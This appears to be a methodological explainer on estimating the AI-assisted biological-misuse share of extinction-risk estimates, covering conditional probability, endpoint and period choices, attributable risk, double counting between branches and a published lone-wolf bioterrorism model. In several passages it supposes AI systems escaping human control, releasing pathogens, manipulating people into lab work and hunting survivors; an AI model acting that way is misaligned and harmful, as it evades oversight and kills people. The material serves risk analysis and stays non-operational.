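# Biological misuse in estimates of extinction risk from AI: building the branch, adding it to the total and testing how much it matters

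## What a branch estimate is and how it enters the total

Artificial intelligence (AI) might lead to human extinction by several routes. People who worry about this often put a single number, called p(doom) for "probability of doom", on the chance that any of them does. One such estimate reached a very large audience in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths, including people using AI to design biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control.

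A reader who sees the 10% may want to know how much of it depends on an assumption about engineered pandemics. If vaccines and disease surveillance improved so much that no engineered pathogen could ever cause a large epidemic, the estimate could fall to 9% or to 3%. Nobody can work out which from the 10% alone.

A branch estimate is the probability of extinction by one route (a branch). The forecaster breaks the route into steps, puts a probability on each step and multiplies them, then adds the result to those for the other routes. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in finding well-supported probabilities.

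### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A probability is a number from 0 (the event can't happen) to 1 (it certainly will). People can estimate probabilities for buses and dice by counting how often something happens. They can't do this for human extinction, so its probability is a measure of how strongly a forecaster expects it, given what the forecaster knows.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. It is written P(B given A), or P(B | A) in textbooks. Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings in some town, and the bus is late on 50% of wet mornings and 10% of dry ones. The probability of a late bus given rain is then 0.5.

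What is the chance that tomorrow is wet and the bus is late? Out of 100 mornings 30 are wet, and on 15 of those 30 the bus is late, so the answer is 15%. The general form of this calculation is the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here that is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The rule holds whether or not rain causes the delay. It also extends to longer chains, as long as every new factor assumes that all the earlier events have happened:

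P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

### The smallest useful tree

The smallest useful tree for extinction risk from AI has three branches: loss of control over AI, biological misuse, and everything else. The biological-misuse branch covers cases where people use AI to help cause an epidemic that ends in extinction.

Each branch begins with an entry event, which starts the counted part of the route. For biological misuse, this could be an epidemic that people caused with help from AI and that exceeds a stated death toll. The entry probability is the chance that this event happens within the stated period. The extinction conditional is the chance that the epidemic causes extinction, given that the entry event has happened. By the chain rule of probability, the branch contribution is the product of the two.

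Ada is an imagined forecaster who is estimating the risk up to 2100. Her numbers are invented and were chosen to be easy to multiply.

| Branch | Entry event | Entry probability | Extinction conditional | Branch contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems escape human control for good | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| Biological misuse | People use AI to help cause an epidemic above the stated death toll | 10% | 10% | 1% |
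| Everything else | Any other AI-related catastrophe of that size | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| **Total estimate** | | | | **5%** |

Ada thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of the epidemic, and a one-in-ten chance that such an epidemic would kill everyone. That gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one percentage point of her five. If somebody persuaded her that the biological route was closed, her total would drop to 4%. (Adding the rows like this is exact only if no case falls under two branches at once.)

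Ben also estimates a total of 5%. He agrees with Ada about the chance of the epidemic but thinks only one such epidemic in a hundred would end in extinction, so his biological contribution is 0.1%. He gives loss of control an entry probability of 11% and an extinction conditional of 40%, so its contribution is 4.4%, higher than Ada's. His last row is the same as hers. If the biological route were closed, his total would fall only from 5% to 4.9%.

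If Ada and Ben published only their totals, they would seem to agree. Asking each for the most likely cause wouldn't help much, since both would answer loss of control. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has the same limitation. It put a standard survey question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the median answer was 10%. It also asked each model to pick the most likely primary cause from four categories. The picks show which cause comes first most often, but not how much of a model's estimate belongs to the other causes. That amount differs tenfold between Ada and Ben.

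Separating the entry probability from the extinction conditional also lets people study one without having a view on the other. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a project that studied only the conditional. His team asked whether an AI could succeed in exterminating humanity, not whether it would try, and considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that even launching all the world's nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors, but they judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. On these judgments, a nuclear branch could have a high entry probability and still add very little to the total. Vermeer's article gives no probabilities to enter in Ada's table, but it does bear on which of her cells should be small.

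Some published calculations have the same two-part structure. Aird's (2020) database of existential-risk estimates includes one for nuclear war, by David Denkenberger. He took an annual probability of nuclear war from earlier work and multiplied it by the damage such a war would do to humanity's long-run prospects, which he estimated from a survey of 31 researchers (seven replied, including Denkenberger himself). The product was a loss of about 0.29% of those prospects per year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got about 0.051%, nearly six times lower. Both men published their models, so a reader can look for the input that changed, which the two totals alone would not allow.

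### Two meanings of "marginal"

The word "marginal" turns up constantly in this subject with two unrelated meanings, and mixing them up can spoil an estimate.

In statistics, a marginal, or unconditional, probability is the chance of an event with nothing else assumed. In the bus example, the bus is late on 22 of every 100 mornings, 15 wet and 7 dry, so the marginal probability of a late bus is 22%.

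In policy papers, marginal risk usually means the risk with AI minus the risk without it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers first estimate a baseline risk for a scenario in which nobody uses language models, using historical rates where possible, and then estimate how much language models add to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

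The two quantities can differ widely even when they concern the same epidemic. Suppose the chance of a human-caused epidemic of the stated size by 2100 is 12% with AI and would be 8% without it, so the added risk is 4 percentage points. By then people might be using AI for nearly all laboratory work, so that 10 of the 12 points involve AI in some way. Ada's entry probability of 10% is this larger figure, which includes epidemics that the culprits would have caused anyway with older tools. If she put the added risk in the cell instead and kept her extinction conditional, the biological contribution would fall from 1% to 0.4%. Either figure is defensible, depending on whether she wants to estimate how likely humanity is to die out along a route that involves AI (the larger figure) or how much safer it would be without AI (the smaller one).

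Loss of control is simpler. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that these scenarios have no baseline, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. Ada's first row is therefore the same on either reading. Because biological risk does have a baseline, *AI and biorisk*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats "AI-agnostic" biological risk separately from AI-enhanced risk.

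Added risk also depends on the baseline, and AI companies don't agree on which to use. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They note that a company that measures each model against the one before could report a tiny added risk every time while the overall level kept climbing. This seems a good reason to distrust any figure for added risk that comes without its baseline.

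When forecasters warn against multiplying marginal estimates, they use "marginal" in the statistical sense, meaning unconditional. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, the unconditional chance of a late bus is 22%, and the chance of both on the same morning is 15%. Multiplying the first two figures gives 6.6%, less than half the true chance of both. The second factor has to be the probability of a late bus given rain, which is 50%. In a chain of steps towards extinction, the same mistake can produce a much larger error.

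### Who publishes totals, and why the parts are missing

Most of the well-known totals come from individuals. Axios' guide *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and collects some of the guesses. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%. Elon Musk puts it at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at between 10% and 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. These estimates cover different outcomes, since some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

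Figures like these lose information as they are repeated. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* attributes the estimate of 10% within ten years to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation started the September argument. Axios attributes it to Hubinger, who was supporting Coxon. If the source of a number can become unclear within weeks, it's no surprise that any reasoning behind it gets lost too.

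Surveys are the other big source. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. Its organisers have run versions of the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One of the 2023 questions asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports those figures alongside answers to an adapted version of the question from the audience of an event at Harvard, whose mean before it began was 50.5%. Some gap was to be expected, because the audience had chosen to come and the wording was slightly different. We can't tell from the answers whether the audience was more worried than the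 researchers about pandemics, about loss of control, or about everything equally, because each person gave only a single overall probability.

Forecasting projects tend to be stricter about definitions. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of stated sizes by stated dates. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. An advantage of including smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, is that people will be able to check those forecasts. But the forecasts divide the risk by size rather than by cause, so they leave open how many of the deaths come from an epidemic.

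Another explanation for the missing parts is that estimates often have none. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", and Axios cites an interview in which he called such figures wild guesses. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the answer from a trusted model, or offering a subjective judgement. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, and that policymakers should know the published probabilities don't come from any validated method.

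Splitting the total into branches doesn't refute this objection, because multiplying one guess by another gives only a guess. But the objection is weaker for some cells of Ada's table than for others, because people can study past epidemics, while there are no past cases of AI systems taking permanent control. Someone who rejects her 35% for loss of control can still argue with her about the 10% for an epidemic.

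Some forecasters publish a separate estimate for each cause. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in 2020, and Aird's database lists his figures for existential catastrophe by 2120: about 10% from unaligned AI, about 3% from engineered pandemics, and about one in six from all causes together. Going by the labels, the risk of people using AI to engineer a pandemic belongs in the 3%, not the 10%. Hubinger's 10% may well include some of that risk, so the two 10% figures may not be comparable.

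Where the parts are missing, the forecaster has to build the branch, and the order of the steps matters. The forecaster first defines the branch to make clear which cases count, then estimates the probability of entering it and the probability of extinction given entry. The next steps are to multiply the probabilities along the branch, combine the result with the contributions of the other routes, and test how far the total moves when the biological numbers change.

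## Defining the branch so that each case is counted once

Another forecaster could share all of Ada's beliefs about AI and epidemics and still write 0.4% or 1.8% where she writes 1%, because her number depends on four decisions she makes before estimating anything: which outcome to count (the endpoint), the date by which it must happen, whether to count the whole risk or only the part that AI adds, and which branch to put a case in when it could belong to two.

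Forecasters have rarely made these decisions in the same way. The table below compares some well-known figures for pathogens with figures for AI and for all causes. The first row comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and the second from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's report on an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Metaculus is a forecasting website. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament and published accounts of it with Bridget Williams (on biological risk) and Rose Hadshar (on AI).

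| Forecasters | Outcome | By | Pathogens | AI | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 1 in 30 (engineered only) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 2.05% | 5% | 19% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Population under 5,000 | 2100 | 1.01% (seven biorisk experts) | 3% (AI experts) | 6% (all experts) |
| Metaculus, 2021 for pathogens | Population falls by over 95% | 2100 | 0.17% | 1.9% | not given |
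| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Population under 5,000 | 2100 | 0.012% | 0.38% | 1% |

None of the pathogen figures is specifically about epidemics that people cause with AI. They record people's views on related questions, so Ada can't copy one into her biological row.

The highest pathogen figure is about 280 times the lowest. Definitions can't explain most of that gap, because the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, with the same endpoint and date, and their answers differ by a factor of 84. Some of the remaining differences come from definitions, and others may come from copying errors. Aird lists a 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, while Williams gives their biological estimate as 0.01%. Misreading a probability of 0.0001 as a percentage would produce this hundredfold difference.

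Newer breakdowns by cause are coarser. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a version with figures for March 2026, reports a Metaculus mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounts for about 3 percentage points of that, which leaves about 2 for all other causes combined, including engineered pandemics.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 59 questions. Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy on short-run questions, and 80 were experts, including 14 on biological risk. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers also had experts and superforecasters debate each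 other.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting each other's forecasts on the long-run questions. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions about 2100. She also notes that the superforecasters won on this measure by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and talk to each other a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people had changed their minds after the debate.

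The organisers kept the extinction questions on pathogens out of these rounds because of information hazards. They worried that a written debate over how a pathogen could kill nearly everyone might produce ideas useful to somebody who wanted to try. Participants instead answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. The precaution seems sensible, but it leaves the pathogen figures without the pages of argument that accompany the AI figures, so a reader can't check whether a respondent was thinking of AI-assisted attacks at all.

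The expert figure is also fragile, because only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey and the median is therefore one person's answer. Williams warns that the experts weren't representative of their field, since the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The superforecasters' figure comes from many more people, but they aren't necessarily better informed about this subject.

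Later results don't settle which group to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for forecasts of biological catastrophe, but accepts that this doesn't make the forecasts correct.

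The format of the answer can also affect the estimate. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, when the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to the subject or to probabilities. It would still help Ada to write her small numbers both ways (1% is 1 in 100, and 0.012% is about 1 in 8,300) and check whether she believes both.

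### The endpoint

Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. An epidemic that left ten million people alive but unable ever to rebuild would meet Ord's definition but not the tournament's, which required fewer than 5,000 survivors.

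The Metaculus figure in the table uses a much lower bar, a 95% fall in population, which would leave 400 million of eight billion people alive. On a related question, listed beside *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), 44 forecasters put the chance of extinction within 20 years of a fall below 400 million at 22%. If they are right, a figure for a 95% fall overstates the risk of extinction several times over.

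A change of endpoint also moves the branches by different amounts. The tournament asked about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, as well as about extinction. Here are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, with natural and engineered pathogens added together:

| Endpoint | Pathogens | AI | Pathogens relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies | 1.8% | 2.13% | about five-sixths |
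| Population under 5,000 | 0.012% | 0.38% | about one-thirtieth |

These forecasters thought pathogens were nearly as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They put the risk of pathogens killing nearly everyone close to zero, because they thought an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity was very unlikely to go that far. Someone who compared the pathogen figure in the top row with the AI figure in the bottom row would conclude that pathogens were almost five times as dangerous as AI.

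Endpoints that include dystopia or loss of power, by contrast, tend to have a smaller biological share than extinction alone, even if the forecaster's view of epidemics is the same in both. The question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example, counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI systems could disempower humanity and leave everyone alive, but it's hard to see how an epidemic could.

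Ada uses extinction as the outcome in every row and counts any population under 5,000 as extinct. This would include a group of 4,000 survivors that might recover, but it makes her biological row comparable with the tournament's.

### The period

Ada is estimating the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100, so the entry event must happen before then, and the probability of extinction given that event must also be for extinction by 2100. Applying the deadline to extinction itself matters little for a fast epidemic, but it could matter for a slow loss of control that began in 2090 and took 30 years to cause extinction.

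Some sources give a yearly risk, and Ada needs to convert it. If an event has a probability r in each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − r. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. Whatever is left over is the chance that the event happens at least once:

P(at least once in n years) = 1 − (1 − r)^n

For a risk of 0.3% a year over 75 years, this gives 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%. Multiplying 0.3% by 75 gives 22.5%. This shortcut is close enough for small risks but fails for large ones. At 2% a year, it gives 150%, while the formula gives 78%.

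The 0.3% comes from the tournament. Williams reports that teams looked at how often in history a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, and most commonly arrived at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams noted that this rate would imply a roughly 20% to 24% chance of such an event by 2100.

Conversely, a probability p over n years corresponds to a yearly rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). Ord's 1 in 30 over the century to 2120 is about 0.034% a year. At that rate, the probability over the 80 years to 2100 is 2.7% rather than 3.3%, which barely narrows the gap with the tournament.

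Yearly figures are easy to underrate. Aird lists an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) of a 0.00019% chance per year of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism. Over a century this comes to 0.019%, which is still about 175 times lower than Ord's figure.

All of this assumes a constant annual rate, which is hard to defend for engineered pathogens. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% a year for the next 25 years and 0.4% a year for the following 50. The average is 0.3%, and the chance over all 75 years is again about 20%. But the chance in the first 25 years is only 2.5%, while a constant 0.3% would give 7.2%. A forecaster who measured the rate in those early years and assumed it would last would put the 75-year risk at 7%, about a third of the true figure.

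Historical rates can overstate or understate future risk. The tournament's forecasters mostly went below the historical rate for natural epidemics, because medicine and public health have improved. For most kinds of attack with biological weapons, most of them counted only actual attacks on the scale in question and found none. That gives a rate of zero over any number of years, yet most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. The same caution applies to the yearly forecasts of AI-assisted attacks that go into the entry probability, since AI is changing much faster than medicine did.

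Asking about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes can make a disagreement look smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were worried about it. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. The groups gave medians of 30% and 40% for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being. They may have agreed more about the distant future, but the second question also covered more outcomes over a longer period, which made a yes much more likely.

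### The whole risk or the part that AI adds

In the example from the previous section, the chance of a large human-caused epidemic by 2100 was 12% with AI and 8% without it. The AI-attributable share expresses the difference as a fraction of the risk:

AI-attributable share = (risk with AI − risk without AI) / risk with AI

Here the share is (12 − 8) / 12, or one third. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of lung cancer among smokers that is due to smoking. As with smoking, the share applies to the group, and we can't tell from it which particular epidemic would have been avoided.

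The denominator of the share is all human-caused epidemics above the stated size, whether or not anyone used AI. Ada's probability of such an epidemic is 12%, so the added risk is one third of 12%, or 4%. It is easy to apply the share to Ada's entry probability of 10% by mistake, which gives 3.3%. That result is too low because the entry probability leaves out the 2 percentage points in which nobody used AI.

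The share also depends on where along the branch Ada measures it. The example so far assumes that AI changes only the number of epidemics. Suppose AI also made them deadlier, so that the chance of extinction given an epidemic was 10% with AI and 5% without. The risk of extinction would then be 1.2% with AI (12% × 10%) and 0.4% without it (8% × 5%), and the AI-attributable share would be two thirds instead of one third.

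AI could also help people to develop vaccines and spot outbreaks. If it lowered the chance of extinction given an epidemic from 10% to 6%, the risk would be 0.72% with AI and 0.8% without it, so AI's share would be negative. A forecaster who counts the whole risk would still record most of that 0.72% as the biological branch, because AI was involved in most of the epidemics.

Someone deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know the added risk, because restrictions could remove only that part. Ada is estimating the whole risk, so she keeps her entry probability of 10%. If she also publishes the 12% and the 8%, other people can work out the added risk.

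### Cases that fit two branches

Four kinds of case are hard to place: a terrorist gets help from AI, a state uses AI in a weapons programme, an AI system escapes human control and then uses a pathogen, or a laboratory has an accident during AI-assisted research.

Ada sorts the cases by asking who decided to release the pathogen. If people made that decision and had help from AI, the case counts as biological misuse, whether they were terrorists or worked for a government. If an AI system outside human control made the decision, the case counts as loss of control, even if the system paid people to do the laboratory work or tricked them into it. If nobody decided to release the pathogen, the release was an accident, such as a leak from a state programme, and goes under "everything else". The estimate excludes epidemics in which AI played no part.

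Published estimates often don't make clear whether they include such cases. One version of the question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covered extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", which could include an attack by a terrorist who used a chatbot. Another covered human "inability to control" advanced AI, which seems to exclude that attack. A forecaster who used answers to the first version in a loss-of-control row and then added a biological row could count the attack twice.

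Ord's table has a similar ambiguity. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI catastrophe, including one in which a system faithfully obeys a malicious owner, and says it is unclear which of them his 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" covers. Ord concentrates on AI systems seizing control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse. If his 1 in 10 includes misuse, an AI-designed pandemic might be counted both there and in his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Separately, Ord cautions that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

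*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) restates the tournament's rule for AI, which counted extinction as "due to AI" if AI was the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This included events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial involvement of AI within the year before. Extinction caused by a terrorist who couldn't have made the pathogen without AI would therefore count as an AI case, and apparently as an engineered-pathogen case too. If the terrorist would have made it anyway, the extinction would count only as an engineered-pathogen case. The one-year limit could also exclude from the AI category an attack that depended on work AI did three years earlier.

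Forecasters seem to have had pathogens in mind when they answered about AI. Hadshar reports that tournament teams discussed AI systems releasing a pathogen, by accident or on purpose. In *Conditional Trees*, eight superforecasters judged how much the answers to various questions would change their forecasts of AI-caused extinction. Whether extinction-level pathogens are feasible was among the five most informative questions. Any double counting is tiny for the tournament's superforecasters, because their whole pathogen figure is 0.012%, against 0.38% for AI. It could be serious for the experts, whose figures were 1.01% and 3%.

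Definitions can also leave cases out. Williams noticed that the experts' overall figures for pathogens were higher than the superforecasters', although the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific pathways such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or non-state actors. One explanation she offers is that the experts were also thinking of an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. The tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government, which may not cover an AI system.

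To see how such choices affect Ada's estimate, suppose that her 1% for biological misuse consists of 0.6 percentage points from terrorists and 0.4 from states. Her 3.5% for loss of control includes 0.7 points from cases in which the AI system uses a pathogen. Her 0.5% for everything else includes 0.1 points from laboratory accidents. These figures are invented, like the rest of her table.

| Treatment of the mixed cases | Loss of control | Biological misuse | Everything else | Total |
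|---|---|---|---|---|
| By who decided on the release (Ada's rule) | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Every AI-related epidemic in the biological branch | 2.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Ada's rule, but state programmes under everything else | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Escaped AI with a pathogen, and accidents, in two branches | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Escaped AI with a pathogen in no branch | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |

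The first three rows give the correct total, although the biological branch is three times as large in the second row as in the third. Any rule that puts each case in exactly one branch will give the correct total. The last two rows give wrong totals, and a reader could not spot the mistake from the individual cells.

State programmes make the biggest difference when a forecaster counts the whole risk. According to Williams, Japan killed at least 1,000 people with biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and nobody even suspects a non-state actor of having killed that many. States can evidently run such programmes without AI. If future programmes use AI routinely, Ada's rule will include cases where AI hardly mattered. Counting only the added risk would remove most of them.

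The second row, which puts every case with a pathogen in one branch, is also reasonable. Better vaccines would help against an epidemic whoever started it, so this version is convenient for somebody who wants to estimate the value of vaccines. Ada prefers her own rule because the extinction conditional is likely to differ between the cases. Many of the tournament's forecasters doubted that a pathogen could reach every isolated community. Terrorists would probably have no way to kill the survivors, while an AI system that was still active after the epidemic might search for them. If she put both cases in one branch, its extinction conditional would be an average of two very different numbers.

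Her rule hides some of the estimate's dependence on biology. If no pathogen could cause a large epidemic, she would remove the 1% for misuse and the 0.1 points for accidents from her total. She might also remove some of the 0.7 points in the loss-of-control row, but probably not all of them, because an AI system without a usable pathogen could use another method. So she notes the 0.7 points next to that row without adding them to the total again.

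## Estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic

Ada's 10% for an AI-assisted epidemic by 2100 is invented. An evidence-based estimate could start from a published model of attacks by individuals, two surveys of experts and forecasters, and a laboratory trial. None of these gives Ada's probability directly, because they cover different culprits and death tolls, and the forecasts are for a single year. But they show which beliefs the entry probability depends on, and researchers have begun to test one of those beliefs.

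### A model of attacks by individuals

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely a "lone wolf" is to cause an epidemic in any one year. Righetti, who works at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, defines a lone wolf as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model excludes states and larger groups, so he suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given ability.

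The model multiplies six quantities:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × share of attacks that become epidemics × deaths per epidemic

Multiplying all the factors except the last gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, which is the part Ada needs. Righetti does the calculation separately for three groups, because the most skilled group is also the smallest.

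He has good statistics for the number of people. He estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a PhD in laboratory biology, are of working age and could afford the equipment. Another 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 200 million others have enough money.

Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and no trouble from the police. Righetti settled on about 20% of the PhDs, 1% of the graduates and 0.1% of everyone else. His sources disagreed widely. In an earlier assessment, 12 experts put highly skilled people at 55% to 75% and novices at 0% to 5%. A larger survey implied 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates. A rough calculation from error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, gave 13% and 0.02%.

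The shares are low partly because people give up. He assumes that about a third of those who put in one month of effort would last three months and 8% would last a year, which he checked against data on diets and gym memberships. Beginners need a long time to learn, and the survey's answers implied that 63% of the successes among graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. To raise the overall rate by much, an AI system would have to help the people who currently quit after three to six months.

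Operational success is the share of these capable people who would also manage everything outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding detection. Someone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more competent than average, so Righetti set the figures higher than he would for the general population, at about 67% for the PhDs and 26% for the other two groups. Some tables in his report label this row as the share "caught or stopped", but the text defines it as the share who succeed, and his totals only work with the text's definition. For the other two groups, the text also mentions 50% and the summary has 33%, but the 26% in his results tables fits his totals best.

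The model assumes that very few people would try. It uses 0.3 attempts a year per million capable PhDs, 0.03 per million graduates and 0.01 per million others. For the graduates, he compared past plots with chemical, biological and similar weapons, which suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, with assassination attempts on American presidents, which suggested about 0.1. He gave little weight to the survey on this point because some answers were so high that he suspected people had misread the question.

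Righetti estimates that an attack that got this far would have a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, with a 90% interval of 10% to 40%. He assumes a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then causes one. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He leaves out much of his reasoning because it is sensitive, so this is the hardest figure for a reader to check.

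### What the model gives with and without AI

The model's AI scenario has two conditions. In a randomised trial, AI must raise the share of graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points. Judges must also give a rating of "satisfactory" to the attack plans that people write with AI's help. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

The table shows the author's inputs, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them. Multiplying these inputs gives the rows for capable people, attacks and epidemics.

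| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |
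| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The last row adds up to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti also ran simulations that drew each input from a range, and got 0.15% and 1.05%. The 90% intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. They overlap a lot, and they are so wide because the estimate multiplies uncertain steps, as a later section explains.

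Without AI, the PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk, even though they are by far the smallest group. In the AI scenario, the graduates account for 60% of the risk. The number of capable people in the simulations rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to try.

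Part of the rise comes from more people trying, rather than from greater skill. The scenario doubles the share of graduates and others who try, on the reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. That's plausible, but it is an assumption about terrorists' motives that a laboratory trial can't confirm. If the share who try stayed the same, the table would give 0.69% instead of 1.14%.

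The operational row doesn't change, although the scenario includes an AI system that helps with operations. Righetti assumes two effects cancel out. AI makes the operational steps easier, but it also brings in less talented people who would otherwise have failed in the laboratory and who are worse at everything else.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% in the AI scenario (0.1% to 3.3%). Their agreement with the author's figures counts for less because they had read a draft containing them, and he notes the risk of anchoring. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap.

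Righetti used the record of natural epidemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. This gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 in the AI scenario. (Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750, but the 2,000 is the median of the simulations, while a few very large epidemics pull up the average of 2.5 million.) Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity. Even in a more extreme scenario, where AI also helps to discover new viruses, the range ends at 100 million. So Ada can use the model to inform her entry probability, but not the extinction conditional.

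### Conditional forecasts, and what happens when the condition comes true

The model starts from individual steps, whereas a survey can ask about the outcome directly and leave the reasoning to each respondent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters, who estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Righetti used answers from this survey for several of his parameters, so his results aren't independent of it.

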